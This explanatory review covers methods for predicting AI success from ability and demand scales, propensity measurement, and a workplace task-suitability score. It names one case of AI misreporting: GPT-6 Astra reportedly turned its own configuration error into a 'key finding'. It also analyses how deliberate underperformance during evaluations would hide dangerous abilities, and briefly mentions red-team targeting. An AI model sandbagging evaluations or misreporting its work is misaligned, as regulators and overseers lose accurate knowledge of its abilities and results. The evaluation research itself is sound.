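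A system could use the same prediction to decline a query or pass it to a person before the model attempts it. Lexin Zhou and others tried something similar in 2022, without demand levels, and their small assessor screened out nearly half of a larger model's failures. With ADeLe, the rating model applies the 18 rubrics one at a time, so screening a short query could easily take more computing than answering it.

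A more ambitious proposal is to mark out safe operating areas, ranges of demands within which a model is reliable enough to use. The paper describes assurance in these areas as "guaranteed", but its results can't support a guarantee. They measure average success on benchmark questions that weren't written to mislead the assessor, while a safety case often depends on rare failures or on people trying to cause them. The profiles could help with deliberate attacks by guiding red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a model is weak at abstract reasoning, a red team could write prompts that require a lot of that reasoning.

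The scales could give regulators a common measure of capability. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluations often refer to levels of capability without defining them. With demand and ability profiles, an auditor could assess whether a model has the abilities that a particular dangerous task requires, and compare the results across models and years. This would need rubrics for those abilities and more items at the top of the scales, where dangerous tasks are likely to fall.

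Microsoft describes policymaking and security auditing as potential uses of the method, but doesn't name any regulator or laboratory that has adopted it. Marko Tešić, one of Prunty's co-authors on the workplace report, works at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that doesn't show that the department uses the method.

### Ability is not inclination

All of these predictions are about whether a model will answer correctly. A correct explanation of how to make a nerve agent therefore counts as a success in the assessor's predictions. Whether the model would agree to give that explanation depends on its propensities, the tendencies that shape how it uses its abilities.

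Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to measure propensities with a version of the ADeLe method. Prunty is the twelfth of the 14 authors. Propensities differ from abilities mainly in that more isn't always better. For example, a model might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15). A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would go for the $500, so only a model between these extremes would choose well.

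Each item therefore has an ideal band instead of a single demand level. If the band runs from l to u and the model's propensity is θ, the chance of success is:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u − θ)))

The first fraction falls toward zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The constant k sets how sharply they fall, and A scales the result so that the chance is 1 in the middle of the band. The curve is also steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance near one half at either edge. If the upper limit is infinite, the model cannot have too much of the propensity, and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

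Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed 12 language models to show each propensity to different degrees, and in most cases the measurements closely followed the instructions. This shows the scale responds to a known change. The four propensities are fairly harmless, though, and the results don't show that the method could measure deception or a desire for power.

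The researchers then checked whether propensities improve an assessor's predictions. They used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, and told the models to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident. The overcautious models could hold back answers they knew. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69 with ADeLe's demand levels alone. Adding the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised it by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities made almost no difference to predictions on familiar material but raised AUROC by 0.019 on held-out benchmarks, where predictions improved for ten of the 12 models.

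These gains are small, and the test is easier than the case that worries safety researchers, in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation and behaves differently afterwards. In this test, the assessor was trained on answers the model gave under the same instructions. An assessor trained only on answers from the evaluation would learn the pattern of underperformance and predict that it would continue.

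The ability profile would be wrong too. A correct answer is fairly good evidence of ability once guessing and contamination are ruled out, but a wrong answer may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it didn't try. A model that failed easy and hard items at random would have an oddly flat curve, which might make an evaluator suspicious, but one that deliberately failed nearly everything above level 3 would look like a weaker model. An employer misled this way may only miss out on a useful system, but a regulator could clear a model whose dangerous abilities were hidden.

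Success is harder to predict on tasks that take many steps. ADeLe's assessors predict success on a single question, but an AI agent chooses each action based on what has happened so far, so nobody can rate all the demands in advance. Small prediction errors also compound. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task about 36% of the time. If the true chance is 91%, a difference equal to the average calibration error on new benchmarks, it will complete the task only about 15% of the time.

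The steps of a real task aren't independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or carry it into everything that follows. Which happens probably depends partly on propensities such as caution and persistence. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks than in single questions, but leave testing this to future work.

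## Matching AI systems to workplace tasks

ADeLe can predict whether an AI system will succeed on a question once somebody has rated what the question demands. Employers rarely have questions rated in this way; they have jobs to be done, such as answering customers or checking stock. Prunty, Marko Tešić, Patrick Quinn, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke designed their August 2026 method for this situation, in research supported by the consulting firm Accenture. The method scores how well each AI system suits each kind of work, so that an organisation can decide what to try first.

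### Asking workers about the work

Some researchers who study AI and jobs ask experts, or a language model in their place, whether AI could do a given task. Others track what people already use chatbots for. Prunty and colleagues object that both approaches depend on the current generation of AI. Usage figures describe only the work people already give to AI, and an expert's guess about an opaque system may soon be out of date.

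The researchers ask workers what their work requires of anyone who does it, person or machine. Jobs change more slowly than models, so when a new model comes out, the researchers can test it and compare the results with the same job descriptions. Workers are also better placed to judge their own jobs than to judge a language model.

Rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items would be ideal, but the researchers decided it was impractical. Employees would have to rate many examples of everything they do, and most jobs have no ready-made collection of tasks for a language model to rate. The researchers instead ask how important each ability is to a job, which is not the same as how much of it the job requires. Language is important to both a receptionist and a treaty negotiator, but the negotiator needs far more of it.

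### From 18 abilities to eight

The 18 workplace abilities differ from ADeLe's 18 scales. They leave out specialist knowledge and cover abilities most adults share, such as several kinds of memory, planning, understanding objects and space, and dealing with other people. The researchers wrote a rubric for each ability and collected 19,535 usable items from 22 benchmarks, including INTUIT. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every item, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

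The researchers dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings of how much each item demanded them were almost uncorrelated. These were attention and inhibitory control (a correlation of 0.09) and prospective memory, or remembering to do what one had planned (−0.03). Correlations for the other 16 abilities ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers also report that for every ability they kept, the two ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weak evidence that the ratings are reliable, because the dropped abilities reached 79% and 82%. Most demands in the collection are low, so the two ratings can easily be close without ranking the items similarly.

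The researchers then merged abilities whose demands tended to rise and fall together, since test results could hardly separate them. This left eight groups, which reflect these particular items more than psychology. They grouped planning with spatial reasoning, for instance, so a system gets the same score for drawing up a strategy as for finding its way around a warehouse.

### How the model estimates abilities

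For each ability that an item requires, the statistical model subtracts the demand from what the system has:

m = c − d

Here d is the item's demand level, c is the natural logarithm of the system's ability, and m is the margin. A positive margin means the system has more of the ability than the item requires.

An item that requires several abilities has several margins, which the model must combine into one chance of success. Averaging them would let a strength make up for a weakness, as when someone with a poor memory for errands plans the day carefully. In other tasks the weakest ability sets the limit. Excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who can't remember how to operate the car. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these extremes, called a soft minimum:

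z = α − ln((e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−mₙ)) / n)

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The intercept α is a constant that raises or lowers every chance of success. Suppose it is zero and a system has margins of +3 and −1. Their average is +1, which would give a 73% chance of success. Under the soft minimum, the two exponential terms are 0.05 and 2.72, which average 1.38, so z is about −0.33 and the chance of success is about 42%. If only the weaker ability counted, the chance would be 27%.

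To profile a real system, the researchers infer the abilities that would best explain its right and wrong answers. They estimate a range of plausible values for each ability, which is wider where the test items provide little evidence. Because the systems share one intercept as their common baseline, adding a new system to the analysis can shift every system's scores, so a company shouldn't compare scores from separate analyses.

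The researchers tested the procedure on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had set themselves. Across the eight abilities, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84, and the lowest was 0.76. But they used the same equations to generate the simulated answers and to estimate abilities from them. The test therefore shows that the method is internally consistent and that the items carry enough information to recover a profile. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show that real AI systems succeed and fail in the way the equations assume. They also chose how much weight the rule gives the weakest ability by checking which setting worked best in the simulations, not which best fitted real answers.

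The simulated agents' log abilities also ranged only from about 1.1 to 4.6, while five of the six real systems scored at least 5.7 for factual memory and below 0.3 for object permanence. The simulations therefore didn't cover the most striking part of the real systems' profiles.

### The six AI systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5-nano). The scores below are log abilities.

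| Ability | What it covers | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Facts and information | 5.6 | 3.0 to 6.3 |
| Social cognition | Other people's beliefs, aims and feelings | 4.1 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Language | Exchanging information in words | 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.0 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, flexibility, self-assessment, spotting patterns | 3.7 | 2.2 to 5.1 |
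| Episodic memory | Past events | 3.2 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, learned skills, imagining outcomes, spatial reasoning | 2.0 | 0.0 to 4.3 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Cause and effect, and what things can be used for | 1.2 | −0.5 to 2.1 |
| Object permanence | Knowing that unseen things still exist | 0.3 | −0.3 to 1.6 |

The researchers describe the six profiles as remarkably similar in shape, because scores vary more between abilities than between systems. The systems still differ on some abilities. GPT-5-nano scores 2.6 on social cognition, while the other five all score above 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's clearest lead is in action planning and simulation, where it scores 4.3 and the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash, scores 2.4.

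The systems seem weak at keeping track of objects, but the size of the weakness is doubtful. They correctly answered 46% of the items that require object permanence, compared with 56% to 65% for the other abilities. From this fairly modest difference, the model estimates a gap of more than five levels between semantic memory and object permanence, which is wider than the whole range of demands in the collection. The three abilities with the lowest scores, object permanence, instrumental reasoning and action planning, are also the ones the model separated least well from other abilities. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score for object permanence but the lowest overall accuracy.

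The test items limit what the profiles can show. They are mostly text, and no item reaches level 5 on any of the eight abilities. For language, 97% are at level 1 or 2. The researchers also tested the models without tools or external memory, whereas companies increasingly use agents that have both. A program that records where everything is could largely make up for a model's poor object permanence.

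The six systems are no longer the leading ones, and none is from Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of the capabilities index run by the research group Epoch AI, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 close behind. Some of the weaknesses may have shrunk since the six models came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second at controlling robots, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Neither result can be converted into a score on the workplace scales.

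### What workers said their jobs require

The researchers collected 539 survey responses, 125 through partner companies and 414 through the recruitment site Prolific. They kept 410, after removing people who didn't finish, scored below half on a quiz about the abilities or took less than ten minutes. The respondents worked in six job domains:

- warehousing and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
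- numerical work, data and programming
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included researching, checking and building rapport. For each activity, they then picked the five abilities an imaginary "robot helper" would need most and divided 100 points among them. Abilities they didn't pick counted as zero.

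Nearly every activity relied on the same core abilities: planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to perform learned skills). Differences between domains were small. Warehouse workers rated spatial reasoning about two points higher than average, and people in hospitality and sales rated theory of mind about 1.7 points higher.

The company and online respondents largely agreed about what each activity requires, with an average correlation of 0.80, but the correlation for using physical tools was only 0.34. After the exclusions, the company sample had one warehouse worker and nobody from manufacturing, so the comparison is little help in judging the results for manual work.

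A more basic problem is that the survey relies on workers to say which abilities matter, and people tend not to notice the ones they all share. An accountant, for example, is unlikely to give points to object permanence, such as knowing that a folder still exists once the drawer is shut. Respondents chose object permanence and spatial reasoning relatively rarely, and the researchers suspect this was because people use both without thinking. The AI systems scored lowest on object permanence, so the method gives little weight to what may be their most serious weakness.

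### The suitability score

The suitability score S is a weighted geometric mean of a system's abilities, with weights from the survey. On the log scale this is an ordinary weighted average:

ln S = w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ

In an invented example, workers say that handling complaints depends 50% on language, 30% on social cognition and 20% on planning. System A has log abilities of 5, 4 and 1, so its weighted score is 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.9. System B has 4 for all three and scores 4.0. If most complaints require more planning than A can manage, A will fail at most of them, yet the scores make the two systems look almost equally suitable.

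The example also shows that the score lets strengths offset weaknesses more than the soft minimum does. The researchers treat this as a policy choice that users can change to suit the task. When they tried settings that emphasised either a system's weakest or its strongest abilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities.

This stability is not very impressive, because almost every activity draws on the same core, so the ranking hardly depends on the activity. On the standard setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, and they also had the highest plain accuracy on the test items, at 73% and 68%. A company choosing among these six systems could have picked the same winner from the average score, without surveying anyone.

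The method is more useful to a company deciding which work to give to AI. Averaged over the six systems, suitability was highest for admin (3.5) and researching (3.3), and lowest for using physical tools (2.4) and long-term planning (2.5). When the researchers also considered how important each activity was to workers, the best places to start were researching, admin and analysing data.

Coding ranked eleventh, well below building rapport, which is surprising given how widely programmers use AI. Only about 20 respondents described what coding requires. Prunty and colleagues also note that people program by planning and applying learned procedures, while AI may reach the same result differently. If so, an employer who knew exactly what a job requires of people could still misjudge how well AI would do it.

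An organisation can also use its own employees' answers. One firm, which the researchers call Company X, supplied 35 responses. Communicating and researching looked like its best opportunities, while problem solving and computer use were important but less suitable. The researchers set the line between high and low suitability at the median, so about half of the tasks would count as highly suitable even if AI systems did all of them badly. They suggest that companies could use a fixed standard instead, though the survey doesn't show what it should be.

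The researchers also interviewed experienced employees about particular duties. For example, a senior customer-service worker at Company X rated the abilities needed to inform customers about their rights, help with their applications and document the conversations. Such ratings can separate duties that the survey groups together, but here they depend on one person's judgement.

### From ranking tasks to predicting success

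Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to an aptitude test that helps an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't replace a probationary period. They never check the scores against results at work, for instance by comparing how AI performs on high-scoring and low-scoring tasks. To turn the scores into predictions of success, they propose rating the demands of workplace tasks directly, as they originally wanted to.

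The researchers also hope to give people some of the same test items, so that an organisation could compare workers with AI systems and divide the work between them. The present collection would be a poor basis for this because most items are at level 1 or 2, and the researchers intended level 1 as something most adults can do. Many skilled workers might therefore get nearly the same score. The researchers also have yet to check the levels against human results. An employer would need much better evidence to reassign people based on such a test than to choose software for a trial.

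Other researchers have tested AI on work directly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade responses from 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of task, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The workers judged 60% of the responses good enough to use without editing. That share ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part.

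These percentages show how often the work met a stated standard, which a suitability score does not. But they don't show why a response failed, and each new model's responses have to be graded. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 grades. Their tasks were also fairly tidy, with all the necessary information in the prompt and responses limited to 700 words.

AI does worse on larger pieces of work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system, Claude Fable 5, matched a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects. The study's AI judge ranked the systems much as people did, but it gave two newer models success rates two to three times as high as people did. A nearly correct ranking can therefore give little idea of how much of the work a client would accept.

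Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work from their own organisation, Epoch. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this can ruin otherwise good work but would barely change a weighted average of abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer versions didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

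The grades that Mertens and colleagues collected could provide a first real test of the suitability scores. If the scores work, people should accept more of a model's responses on the kinds of task where it scores higher. The scores would also have to predict acceptance better than the model's average benchmark result does. Otherwise, the survey and the eight abilities would add nothing to the prediction.
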